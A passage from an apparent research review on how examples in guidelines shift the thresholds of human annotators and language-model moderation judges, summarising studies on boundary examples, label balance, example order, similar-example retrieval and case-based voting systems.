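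*Human Active Learning* (Castro, Kalish and colleagues, 2008) found that examples that close in on the boundary between two categories can work very well. The study showed 33 students pictures of alien eggs that ranged from spiky to smooth. Spiky eggs usually hatched snakes and smooth ones usually hatched birds, and the students had to find the shape at which this changed. One group saw random eggs, one chose its own, and one saw eggs chosen by an algorithm that repeatedly halved the range where the boundary could be. If no label is wrong, this method leaves an error of at most 2^(−(*n*+1)) of the scale after *n* examples, so five examples locate a boundary on the ten-point severity scale to within 0.16 points. With random examples, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/*n*. The students who saw the algorithm's choices seemed to make the best estimates, though there were only six of them.

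Castro and colleagues' task was unusually favourable to boundary examples. They told the students that the eggs varied along one dimension, and the students estimated the boundary by scrolling through the whole range of shapes to the one they wanted. The students never had to label a new egg, whereas Patil and colleagues' participants saw one line at a time and had to label it from memory.

How well people learn from examples depends a great deal on whether they already know what to look for. In Basu and Christensen (2013), *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, participants learned to tell safe mushrooms from poisonous ones by a combination of measurements, such as stem width and cap height. In a pilot study with 13 people and three measurements, people answered 53.6% of questions correctly after practicing on the cases closest to the boundary, barely better than guessing, and 71.7%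 after practicing on random cases. Participants complained bitterly that the boundary cases were confusing. Two mushrooms just on opposite sides of the boundary may differ slightly in every measurement, so comparing them doesn't show which differences matter.

Pashler and Mozer, in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?* (2013), tested this explanation more directly. They compared practice on only difficult cases with practice that began with exaggerated differences and became harder. In one experiment, students judged whether a tone was longer or shorter than half a second, so they knew exactly what to pay attention to. On the final test of difficult tones, those who had started with easy ones got 67.8% right and the others 66.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

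In another experiment, 35 students sorted cartoon demons into two groups. Only the height of the horns mattered, but the demons also varied in eye size, brightness and whether they had a nose. Students who started with exaggerated horns later got 69.0% of the difficult cases right. Those who practised only on difficult cases got 49.0%, no better than guessing, even after sorting 480 demons with feedback. The first group had learned from the easy cases that horn height mattered. The advantage of starting with easy cases doesn't always last. With colours that varied in several ways, it faded once the feedback stopped.

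A written rule names the feature that matters, which helps people notice it, as the exaggerated horns did. Moderators who know that only ridicule of a person counts can learn from a boundary pair that shows where ridicule begins. If the rule is only "remove harmful comments", the same pair could leave them guessing whether what mattered was the swear word, the topic or the target. The case for boundary examples is therefore stronger when the rule is specific.

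### When raters can reread the examples

In most of these experiments, people had to remember the examples, but a rater can usually reopen the guideline. If boundary examples work less well because people recall too few cases, rereading should help. A rater who compares a comment with every relevant example resembles the version of the model with ample memory, in which clear, spread and near-boundary sets worked equally well. If raters behave like that model, rereading should make boundary examples as useful as clear ones, but not more useful.

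Boundary examples also limit the error when the author misjudges severity. The clear pair at 2 and 10 works well in the model because its midpoint, 6, happens to be a sensible threshold. If an equally clear violating example at 8 replaces the one at 10, the midpoint drops to 5, and a rater who goes by similarity flags the harsh but permitted review at 5.5 with a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.27. Few authors could tell whether the example at 8 or the one at 10 balances the acceptable example at 2. With the boundary pair, the midpoint must fall between 5.5 and 7.

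There is little direct evidence on rereading examples. In Basu and Christensen's main study, which 54 people completed, earlier mushrooms and their labels stayed on the screen during both practice and the test. Practice that moved from easy to hard cases and concentrated on each learner's weak areas raised accuracy from 61% to 73%, compared with random practice. Concentrating on weak areas without starting from easy cases brought no significant improvement. It led to harder practice cases, and learners did markedly worse on the easiest test items. The selection of examples therefore mattered even though learners could look back at earlier ones. But these learners had to work out the category without a written rule, and every group could see the earlier examples, so the study can't show how much rereading helped.

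## What examples in instructions do to human annotators

Annotation projects hire many people to work from written instructions, so the examples in those instructions should affect the data. The clearest evidence of this comes from people who write new items for a dataset. Studies of people who rate items have mostly changed the rule and the examples together, which makes it hard to tell which mattered.

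### Writers who copy the examples

Crowd workers wrote many of the questions that researchers use to test language models. They usually received a short description of the task and a few sample questions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared these samples with the workers' questions in 14 datasets. For each dataset, they collected recurring phrases of at least two words from the samples, merged similar ones and called the most frequent the dominant pattern. For example, in a task about the duration of events, all three samples contained "how long". On average, 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of the workers' questions followed the dominant pattern.

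The pattern was usually no more common among the workers' questions than among the samples. Parmar and colleagues list five exceptions, where workers amplified it:

| Dataset | Typical wording | Number of samples | Share of samples | Share of training questions | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | "Would you" | 18 | 72.2% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| DuoRC | "Who is" | 10 | 70.0% | 85.1% | 84.0% |
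| MultiRC | "What is" | 7 | 14.3% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| Quoref | "What is the name" | 11 | 36.4% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| ROPES | "Which is" | 14 | 42.9% | 74.1% | 20.7% |

Four of these datasets had more samples than average, so a longer list of examples doesn't necessarily prevent copying. Two of the cases are weak evidence, though. MultiRC's 14.3% is a single sample out of seven, and people often begin questions with "what is" anyway. In ROPES, the pattern became more common only in the training questions.

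A shared pattern does not prove copying, because whoever wrote the instructions and the workers may both have chosen the most natural wording. To test this, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write five questions for each of two tasks, from instructions with and without examples. In the task about durations, 38% of the questions used "how long" without examples and 68% with them. In the task about identifying who or what a text refers to, "what is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. The number of different patterns fell from 10 to 4 in the first task and from 9 to 5 in the second. The experiment is small, but the changes are large and suggest that the examples caused much of the repetition, although "how long" was common even without them.

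The repetition affects test scores. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern. The smaller models had an average F1 score (a measure of correct answers, from 0 to 100) of 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. On DROP, a test of numerical reasoning, the scores were 75.7 and 31.8. Training on all questions narrowed the average gap, with scores of 56.4 and 52.4.

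Larger models had smaller gaps, with 54.5 against 50.0 after training on the pattern alone and 54.8 against 53.4 after full training. However, the larger models' averages leave out DROP. Leaving it out for the smaller models too shrinks their gap after training on the pattern alone from 13.7 points to 8.6, so model size explains less of the difference than it appears to from the published averages.

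The study shows that people pick up the surface features of examples. It is no evidence about thresholds, because these workers rated nothing, and a writer can borrow an example's wording without forming any view on where the line between two labels lies. The finding still matters when a safety team asks workers to write test cases. If the video site wanted humiliating comments to test its classifier and gave only jokes about weight as examples, it would probably get many more jokes about weight. The site would then learn little about how the classifier handles jokes about a divorce.

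### Detailed guidelines and agreement

In the hate speech experiment, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 crowd workers into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave its personal view. The second decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with a link to detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the second group but received only a short definition that required a post to be abusive and target a protected group.

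The table shows how often raters agreed. It also gives Fleiss' kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

| Group | Agreement | κ | Share of the less common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 | 20–21% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 20% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 17–18% |

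Röttger and colleagues do not report flag rates, so the last column is a reconstruction that assumes the agreement figures are averages over pairs of raters. If *p* is the share of "hateful" labels, chance agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For the personal-view group, the formula for κ gives a chance agreement of about 0.67, so *p* is about 0.2 or 0.8, but the figures don't determine which. If the same label was the less common one in all three groups, the detailed guidelines changed the flag rate by only about three points while raising agreement by about 20. The labels are public, so anyone can check this.

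The guidelines contained a much more detailed rule than the short definition, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any examples in them. The posts were also unusually hard to rate, because Röttger and colleagues chose only those on which three earlier raters had split two to one. More detail may not always help. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, cites a study in which more annotators agreed about toxicity when the guideline was more generic.

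### Adding examples between rounds

Some projects add examples partway through, so agreement can be compared before and after. In *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) had two doctoral students label passages in which reviewers of scientific papers might have relied on a superficial objection, such as that a result is "not surprising". The students chose among more than a dozen types of objection or marked the passage as unproblematic. They worked in three rounds, and new annotators later repeated all three on the same passages.

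| Round | Guideline | Passages | κ, first pair | κ, new annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing guideline | 50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2 | More types and fuller descriptions | The same 50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3 | Round 2 guideline plus examples of each type | 50 new ones | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The rule stayed fixed between the second and third rounds, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of examples than the hate speech experiment does. But the passages changed, and the annotators had more practice by the third round. Easier passages would have raised agreement in both sets of annotators, so finding the increase in both doesn't rule out that explanation. With only 50 passages per round, the standard error of the difference is at least 0.1, so the increase of 0.14 could also be due to chance.

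Even a reliable increase in agreement would not show what threshold the raters now use. Suppose half of the video site's moderators have a threshold of 5.5 and the other half 6.5. With the distribution of severity used earlier and no noise, they flag 16.6% of reported comments on average, and the two halves disagree about every comment between the thresholds. New examples could produce perfect agreement by moving everyone to 6.5, which would lower the flag rate to 10.6%, or to 5.5, which would raise it to 22.7%. The examples that Purkayastha and colleagues added all illustrated faulty objections, so they might have made annotators more inclined to find fault, but kappa can't show whether they did.

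In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, a study of misogynistic tweets by Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 109 workers labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not. They then labelled 15 other tweets with a choice of five types of hate speech or "not hate speech". Combining the published averages for groups of workers gives a flag rate of about 36% in the first phase and 59% in the second. Agreement with experts on whether a tweet was hateful fell from about 64% to 59%. The experts considered 36% of the tweets in the dataset hateful, so the workers flagged far too many in the second phase.

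The examples could have contributed. According to the paper's description of its method, the instructions gave two example tweets for every label, so two of the four examples in the first phase were hateful, and ten of the twelve in the second. But elsewhere the paper says the first phase had no examples. The labels also changed, so a worker who picked one at random would flag half of the tweets in the first phase and five sixths in the second. All workers also completed the phases in the same order. The study therefore shows that flag rates can rise sharply when instructions and labels change together, but not that the examples caused the rise.

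Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers, whose answers help explain why examples might matter. Most put the instructions above their own opinions because a requester can refuse to pay for work that doesn't follow the instructions. One worker would use their own idea of hate speech only if the instructions gave no definition, and found a set of examples "always helpful". Several looked for keywords that stood out, which could lead a rater to flag a harmless comment because it shares a word with an example of a violation.

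### The same guideline, different readers

People may also respond differently to the same instructions. For *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) asked 1,013 Americans whether sentences about cloning or the minimum wage contained arguments. Each person labelled about ten of the 600 sentences using one of four guidelines, assigned at random. The guidelines came from earlier projects and ranged from one that accepted any opinionated claim to one that required evidence. The researchers recruited similar numbers of liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men for each guideline.

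People labelled the fewest sentences as arguments under the strictest guideline. Under the three stricter guidelines, conservatives and men, especially conservative men, labelled more sentences as arguments than liberals and women did. Under the most permissive guideline, neither politics nor gender made a significant difference. The statistical tests seem to treat every label as independent, although each person gave about ten, so they probably overstate the certainty of these gaps.

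Groups with the same flag rate may still flag different items. Agreement between the groups was also low with the most permissive guideline, although they found about the same number of arguments. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that guideline complexity does not explain the differences between groups.

The study's labels concern arguments, not harm, and its four guidelines differ in definitions and wording as well as examples, so it can't show that examples affect groups differently. But it gives a good reason to look at groups separately, because a new example could make some raters stricter and others more lenient without changing the overall flag rate.

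### Reflection before rating

Another experiment kept the labels and the question the same but changed what people did before rating. In Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), *Activating the Annotator*, 104 people each rated ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). Before rating, 60 of them read a short description of a dispute related to the topic, such as a boycott of a bakery for celebrating a minority's religious holiday. A language model then asked them about their own experience and summarized their answers in a first-person account, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without these steps.

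People who had reflected gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 in the control group. The share of "clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5% to 17.3%, so a platform that removed only posts with this rating would have almost twice the flag rate for the same posts. The average rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 for posts about religion but barely changed for posts about gender, where people's ratings moved in opposite directions.

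Munir and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have rated the posts as more harmful because they sensed that the researchers expected it. Their main argument against this explanation is that a cue shared by all participants should have made their ratings more alike, but agreement was lower after reflection than in the control group (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.066 versus 0.111). This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a cue that influenced only some people would also lower agreement. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the description of the dispute from the effects of the conversation and the written account.

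It is hard to say whether the shift is a bias. The labelling was descriptive, so the standard is the rater's own view, but that view may change when the rater remembers a relevant experience. Munir and colleagues regard the more varied ratings as an improvement for descriptive labelling, though such variation would be a problem for a platform that wants everyone to apply one rule.

The experiment is the most direct evidence among these studies that what people consider beforehand can change how harmful they find a post, although it did not vary any guideline examples and the participants supplied much of the material themselves. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary content, since the researchers deliberately wrote posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) cites work by Sap and colleagues in which another kind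 of preparation, priming, reduced a known bias by making annotators more sensitive to differences in dialect.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to randomly assign raters to versions of a safety guideline that differ only in their boundary examples. The workflow in *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) does use boundary examples. Workers first look for cases that the instructions leave unclear, the person in charge labels some of them, and other workers then label the data with those cases added to the instructions. But labeling an unclear case extends the rule, so workers who label similar cases the same way are following the extended rule rather than showing bias. A test for bias would need examples whose labels already follow from the written guideline.

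Other experiments vary a single feature of the task but not its labelled examples. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) changed how the screens presented the task of labelling hate speech and offensive language, and Toker and colleagues changed which unlabelled reviews people rated first. In their lecture experiment, Murphy and Constans changed the examples on a rating scale, but participants judged teaching, and the examples described events from the lectures.

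These studies make it reasonable to expect that guideline examples have some influence on safety labels, but we can't estimate its size from them. Suppose the site replaces the weight joke with a milder violation as its only violating example. To predict the change in the flag rate, we would have to assume that raters treat examples of harm as they treat examples of poor teaching, and that the written rule doesn't change the size of the effect.

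### Guidelines that readers cannot check

Researchers could look for such effects in existing datasets if they knew which examples the raters had seen, but most papers don't provide this information. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, surveyed 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers released the guidelines for only 34.1% of the tasks. They described how annotators were trained for 18.7%, but how they were recruited for 90.4%. Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech did not consistently report more than others.

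A language model extracted these figures, and it matched human-checked answers about as well as individual people matched each other. The true share of guidelines that are released may be lower, because the survey selected papers that mentioned human annotation in their title or abstract, and such papers may document it more carefully. The survey gives no separate figure for examples, but published guidelines may omit the examples that raters saw, so the share of tasks whose examples a reader can check is probably lower still.

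Unpublished guidelines have already hampered research on how guidelines affect annotators. One of the four guidelines that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues wanted to compare was not public, so they rebuilt it from the description in the original paper and asked its authors to confirm that the rebuilt version was similar. Such a description may be enough to reconstruct a definition, but it seldom includes the guideline's examples. Outsiders know even less about many commercial guidelines. Röttger and colleagues mention that 300 pages of Facebook's rules for moderators became public in 2021 through a whistleblower.

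## Examples in the prompt of a language model judge

A language model judge processes the policy, the guideline examples and the new item together as text, then computes a probability for each possible next word. If the prompt asks whether a comment violates the policy, the judge normally answers "Yes" when that is the most likely word. The examples change these probabilities but not the model itself. Their influence doesn't wear off, because the judge processes them again with every comment.

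A judge's ratings can depend on the severity of the examples, the balance of their labels, their order and their similarity to the item being rated. These influences are hard to separate. For instance, adding a severe violation also adds another "violating" label to the prompt.

### One extreme example

*Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) is the most direct test of severity, though its models are now several generations old. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues gave a Google model a policy against toxic comments and a few labelled examples, and it flagged 1,441 of 5,000 comments. They then added one more violating example, in which someone insults another person with an anti-gay slur, demands a citation and mocks the person's grammar. With that example added, the model flagged 1,166 comments, 19% fewer.

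Adding training examples of a class usually makes an ordinary classifier predict that class more often. Mittal and colleagues suggest that their judge instead treated the examples in its prompt as typical violations, so it stopped counting milder comments as violations. A prototype theory and a contrast effect both predict that the judge would flag fewer comments, whereas the generalized context model predicts that it would flag slightly more.

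The experiment had few controls. Mittal and colleagues do not report adding a mild violation or an acceptable comment for comparison, so perhaps any additional example would have lowered the count. They tested only one comment, which may have differed from the other examples in more than severity. For instance, a slur against a group could have led the judge to look for slurs. They also don't report moving the example to another position. Because they give only the total number of flags, we can't tell whether the judge missed more violations or made fewer false alarms.

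The counts also don't match the paper's accuracy table. Half of the 5,000 test comments were toxic. According to the table, the original prompt caught 77.4% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the others, which would be about 2,350 flags rather than the reported 1,441. A test set with about 20% toxic comments would produce the lower number, so this experiment may have used a different sample or model. Because of this mismatch, the size of the effect is less trustworthy than its direction.

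The accuracy table allows a better comparison because it covers several versions of the prompt with the same 540-billion-parameter model. The last two columns below show the sensitivity (*d*′) and threshold (*c*) calculated from its figures. A lower *c* means a stricter judge.

| Prompt | Toxic comments flagged | Other comments flagged | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 73.1% | 13.0% | 1.74 | 0.26 |
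| Policy and explained examples | 77.4% | 16.5% | 1.73 | 0.11 |
| Policy and examples without explanations | 76.4% | 19.2% | 1.59 | 0.08 |
| Examples without policy or explanations | 73.4% | 17.4% | 1.56 | 0.16 |

Adding the explained examples to the policy made the judge stricter but no better at telling toxic comments from others. Almost all of the change was a lower threshold for calling a comment toxic. Examples without explanations lowered the threshold about as much, but they also seem to have made the judge less accurate. The explanations in the prompt presumably prevented that loss of accuracy. The judge's own explanations can't have improved its answers, because it wrote them after answering.

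The experiments on newer models described below replace whole sets of examples or change their labels, so they don't show whether one extreme case still has this effect. The closest observation is in Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were using a judge to score a financial assistant's answers, and when they added one example of a four-point answer to the judge's prompt, the scores of unrelated answers shifted. This led them to begin their study, but they don't report the direction or size of the shift.

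### The balance of labels

A guideline author worried about harm may collect mostly examples of violations. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested what happens when every example has the same label. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters sorted short descriptions into two categories. In one task, they saw eight labelled examples and then decided whether a phrase such as "barks, fetches sticks" described a dog or a cat. With balanced labels, the models sorted 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions correctly. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", accuracy on the dog descriptions fell to 12% or less.

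One differing label among the examples can matter. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, got 42% right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, but none right with eight "cat" labels.

The models seem to use the labels in the prompt as a list of permitted answers. When Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and the correct answer less than 0.2%. Measurements inside one model showed that its middle layers represented the correct answer and later layers overrode it. In the threshold model, this resembles a rater who changes the label on a comment while their impression of it stays the same.

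A moderation judge would probably show a much weaker effect. Liu mostly tested base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and the prompts contained no written rule. Two models trained to follow instructions also showed large effects with the bare prompt, but the usual chat format reduced the loss of accuracy to 18 percentage points for one and reversed the effect for the other. A policy that names both labels may also help, since the judge then doesn't have to infer the possible answers from the examples.

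The label balance and the severity of examples can have opposite effects. Mittal and colleagues' judge flagged fewer comments with one more violating example in its prompt, although the change in balance alone should have led it to flag more. If the result is reliable, the example's severity had a larger effect than its label.

### The order of examples

Order had an equally drastic effect in Liu's experiments. When seven examples had a label that was wrong for the test item and one had the right label, accuracy was 100% if that one came last, directly before the test item, and 0% if it came first. A moderation prompt that lists all its acceptable cases and then all its violations might therefore produce more flags than the same prompt in the opposite order. Liu's tasks were too simple to show how large this effect would be in a capable judge.

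Li and colleagues tested larger models, though they changed the order of the score descriptions rather than labelled cases. Five judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored answers from 1 to 5 on four datasets. The prompt described each score, normally starting with 1. Starting with 5 instead, with the same descriptions, changed 20% to 46% of the scores, depending on the judge and dataset. The average change was 0.2 to 0.5 points.

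The overall distribution of scores stayed similar for every judge except the smallest, so most of these changes apparently cancelled out. A moderation team that looked only at its flag rate could miss them. GPT-4o's scores agreed slightly better with human scores when the descriptions started with 5 than when they followed the usual order.

### Typical, random and similar examples

Platforms have millions of past decisions, so they can choose examples automatically, even a different set for each post. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this with posts from the social network Bluesky. They labelled 4,000 posts themselves and compared their labels with those of language models that process both text and images.

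One version of the prompt contained a written policy of about 3,000 words, with a short definition of each label, the reasons behind the rules and detailed criteria. Another kept only the definitions and added past decisions by Bluesky's moderation service, ten for each of nine kinds of violation, along with ten safe posts. To choose these examples, the researchers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar posts get similar numbers. They tested three methods:

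- Random examples were any posts that had received the label.
- Prototypical examples were the posts closest to the average embedding for the label.
- Most-similar examples were the posts under each label that most resembled the post the judge had to classify.

The table shows the combined results of ten models for 1,000 randomly chosen posts, about 24 of which violated the policy. A false alarm is a safe post that a judge flagged.

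| Examples | False alarm rate | False alarms for rudeness |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical | 13.6% | 523 |
| Random | 17.2% | 700 |
| Most similar | 28.7% | 1,247 |

Every method used the same definitions and the same number of examples per label, so the choice of example posts must account for the differences. Llama 4 flagged 49% of the posts with the most similar examples and 23% with prototypical ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash varied much less, flagging less than 6% with every method. For most models, prototypical examples gave the best balance between catching violations and avoiding false alarms.

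More relevant examples made the judges worse, and Majumdar and colleagues suspect this is because the models matched superficial words and images instead of judging what a post meant. The method also had to find ten "rude" examples for every post being judged, even a harmless one. If someone jokes about a terrible football match, it finds the ten rude examples most like that joke. The safe examples all came from organizations such as newspapers and universities, so even the closest of them might resemble the joke less than the rude ones do.

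The generalized context model gives an idea of how this could happen, although nobody knows whether judges follow it. Suppose a prompt contains 30 violating and 10 safe examples. With prototypical examples, the joke is 4 points away from each violation and 2 points from each safe post. With *c* = 1, the chance of a flag is

30e^(−4) / (30e^(−4) + 10e^(−2)) = 0.29.

With only 10 violating examples, the chance of a flag would be 0.12, so the imbalance alone more than doubles it. If the most similar violations are 2.5 points from the joke and the most similar safe posts are 1.5 points from it, the chance rises to 0.52, because both groups have moved closer to the joke but the violations have moved by more.

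Similar examples don't always make a judge worse. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) gave four language models up to six similar examples for detecting toxic text. The examples improved GPT-4o's results only with three or more, and did not help the other models. The study doesn't show whether the examples changed how often the models flagged text.

### Examples compared with a written policy

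Majumdar and colleagues also compared prototypical examples with the full written policy. Recall is the share of violations that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged posts that were violations. The table shows both for the random posts.

| Judge | Recall, policy | Recall, examples | Precision, policy | Precision, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
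| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 Terra caught more violations with examples but also raised more false alarms, as judges with a lower threshold would. The sample contained few violations, so Gemma 4's higher recall amounted to catching 22 instead of 16, while its false alarms rose from about 22 to 49.

The same pattern appeared in another 1,000 posts that resembled ones Bluesky had moderated. Gemma 4's recall rose from 0.88 to 0.98, and its precision fell from 0.75 to 0.70. About 35% of these posts were violations, so chance has less influence on the result.

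The examples may not be the cause, because the prompts differed in several ways:

- Violating examples outnumbered safe ones by 90 to 10. Open-weight models such as Gemma 4 couldn't process that many posts at once, so they received them in three separate prompts, with ratios of 40, 20 and 30 to 10.
- The researchers counted a post as flagged if Gemma 4 flagged it in any of these three prompts. If the errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 1.7% per prompt would add up to 5.0%, which is about the rate they observed.
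- The prompts with examples left out the detailed criteria. In the tests without examples, adding those criteria to the definitions roughly halved the flag rates.
- Some examples probably had the wrong label. When the researchers checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky's service had labelled as violations, they judged 16% of them safe.

GPT-5.6 Terra also became stricter, but the researchers split the examples into several prompts only for the open-weight models, so the splitting can't explain the whole pattern. The imbalance and the missing criteria remain possible explanations. Telling them apart would require a prompt with the full policy and equal numbers of violating and safe examples.

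In a set of posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma 4 called 27 posts safe when given the written policy but flagged them when given examples. The researchers agreed with the policy-based judgment on 22 of the 27. Many of these posts contained mild profanity or political argument, which the written criteria explicitly allowed. Someone who had read only examples of rude posts could easily miss that exception.

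Overall, the best models did about equally well with examples and with the policy. With examples, however, Gemma 4 processed posts about 6.5 times more slowly, and GPT-5.6 Terra cost 32 times as much.

### Cases that vote

Some systems let past cases decide without asking a language model for a verdict. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built one at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It has a library of 40,000 labelled posts and handles a new post in four steps:

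1. A language model summarizes the post in a fixed format and copies out the phrases most likely to matter. It doesn't assign a label.
2. A second model turns the summary into an embedding.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in the library.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own label, provided that it is similar enough to the new post. The label with the most votes wins, and if no case is similar enough, a person reviews the post.

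The library is the system's only source of policy. Moderators change the policy by relabeling the affected cases, without having to retrain a model or rewrite a prompt.

To test this, Lu and colleagues used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They drew the library from 40,000 of these posts and set aside 5,000 others for the test. The company then added exceptions to its policy, which changed the labels of a fifth of the posts. Averaged over the four levels, CaseLaw's precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9% after the change, and its recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. A language model given similar cases as examples, from a library that nobody had updated, fell from 64.9% to 54.1% in precision and from 64.9% to 53.8% in recall.

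The comparison shows that relabelling works, but not that voting adapts better than a judge would. The other system still had examples that contradicted the new policy, so it was bound to do worse. Besides changing labels, the researchers revised settings such as each case's similarity threshold, which determines how closely a new post must resemble the case before that case gets a vote. Relabelling can also be a lot of work, since about 8,000 cases in the library needed a new label if the changes were spread evenly.

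A language model given the written policy without examples had a precision of only about 50% before the change and 46% after it. Written instructions did far better than examples on Bluesky. The Chinese policy may have been harder to apply from text alone because many violations were implicit, but the models and tasks differed too much to identify the reason.

Suppose the video site used this system and decided to allow comments like "Whoever told you that you could sing owes you an apology." Moderators would relabel the cases that resemble it, and similar new comments would then stay up. A joke about the singer's weight might also stay up if it were phrased the same way and most of its 16 nearest cases had been relabelled. The rule determines the verdict on that joke, so the changed verdict would be a bias, even though every case in the library was labelled correctly.

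Using more cases makes such accidents less likely. When Lu and colleagues increased the number from 4 to 16, precision for safe posts rose from 77% to 85% and recall from 76% to 88%. Going from 16 to 24 made little difference. They also recommend keeping similar numbers of cases for each label, because a label with more cases can otherwise win votes for that reason alone. Near-duplicates can also cause a single labelling mistake to count several times.

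### Examples with scores

The prompt for a judge that gives scores may include an example with a score attached, which resembles a scale anchor. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested such examples with GPT-5.4 on 1,753 questions, each with four possible answers. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10, and a question counted as correct if the best answer alone got the highest score. In some tests, the prompt also included a different question with one answer and the score the model had given that answer earlier.

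| Addition to the prompt | Accuracy, one score per answer | Accuracy, average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A poor answer with its score | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| A good answer with its score | 72.4% | – |
| One sentence stating what to look for | 74.7% | 83.6% |

The baseline has a margin of error of about two points, so the small advantage of a poor example over a good one could be due to chance. An example from an unrelated category helped as much as a good one from the same category, which suggests that the example's content mattered little. When the researchers averaged eight scores, the poor example no longer helped, but the written sentence still did.

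On the 441 questions about safety, accuracy was 87.3% without an example, 89.9% with a poor one and 87.7% with a good one, each with a margin of error of about three points.

This measure can't detect a shift that affects all four answers equally. If an example lowers their scores from 9, 7, 6 and 4 to 8, 6, 5 and 3, the best answer still wins, but a site that accepts every answer scoring at least 7 would accept one instead of two. The study shows that scored examples did little to improve this model's rankings, but it doesn't show how much they affect which answers pass a threshold.

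Li and colleagues studied the effect of the scores themselves by giving five judges a reference answer, meaning another answer to the same question, with a score from 1 to 5. When that score was from 1 to 4, three of the judges tended to give the new answer a similar score. This assimilation resembles the pull of an irrelevant prior score that Kapetanovic and colleagues found. Unlike that prior score, a reference answer contains relevant information, but its quality shouldn't determine how a judge rates a different answer.

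Adding reference answers with the full 5 points to the prompt changed 35% to 49% of the judges' scores. These changes were mostly improvements, since the judges then agreed best with human scores. A good answer probably showed them what the question required, so a large effect on the scores does not by itself show bias.

One study may have found a much larger effect than the other because they used different kinds of examples. A reference answer addresses the question being judged, whereas Lail and Markham's examples addressed a different question, as most guideline examples do. Both studies measured the general quality of answers, so neither shows how a scored example would affect a decision to remove a comment.

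### Judges trained to read policies

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no separate place for examples, so developers must write any examples into the policy. The model writes out its reasoning, which developers can read, before it gives a verdict.

OpenAI's announcement encourages developers to keep revising the policy until the model performs well, but gives no advice on examples. The tutorial described earlier recommends a few boundary examples, but none of the experiments above tested these. The experiments do give some reason to include examples with both labels and to be careful with examples of extreme violations.

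It isn't clear whether training on policies makes a judge less sensitive to examples. Rewarding a model for matching experts' judgments, as OpenAI did with its internal version, might teach it to rely on the rules, but could also teach it that the examples are an efficient guide to what the experts want.

Training a model to apply any policy in its prompt doesn't guarantee a sensible threshold either. Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral, a small model trained this way. With the Bluesky policy and no examples, it flagged 34% of the random posts, although only about 2.4% were violations. A general-purpose model from the same company flagged 10%. Part of the difference may be because the researchers asked Shieldstral about ten labels separately and counted a post as flagged if any answer was positive.

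A judge's written reasoning may help developers notice when it has relied on an example, for instance if it compares a comment with the wrong case. Reasoning that mentions only the policy is weaker evidence that the examples had no influence. When Mittal and colleagues trained their judge further on labelled comments, some of its answers changed, and its explanations changed to match. That judge gave its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could simply justify the answer. In gpt-oss-safeguard, the reasoning comes first and can affect the verdict, but it may still omit the influence of an example.

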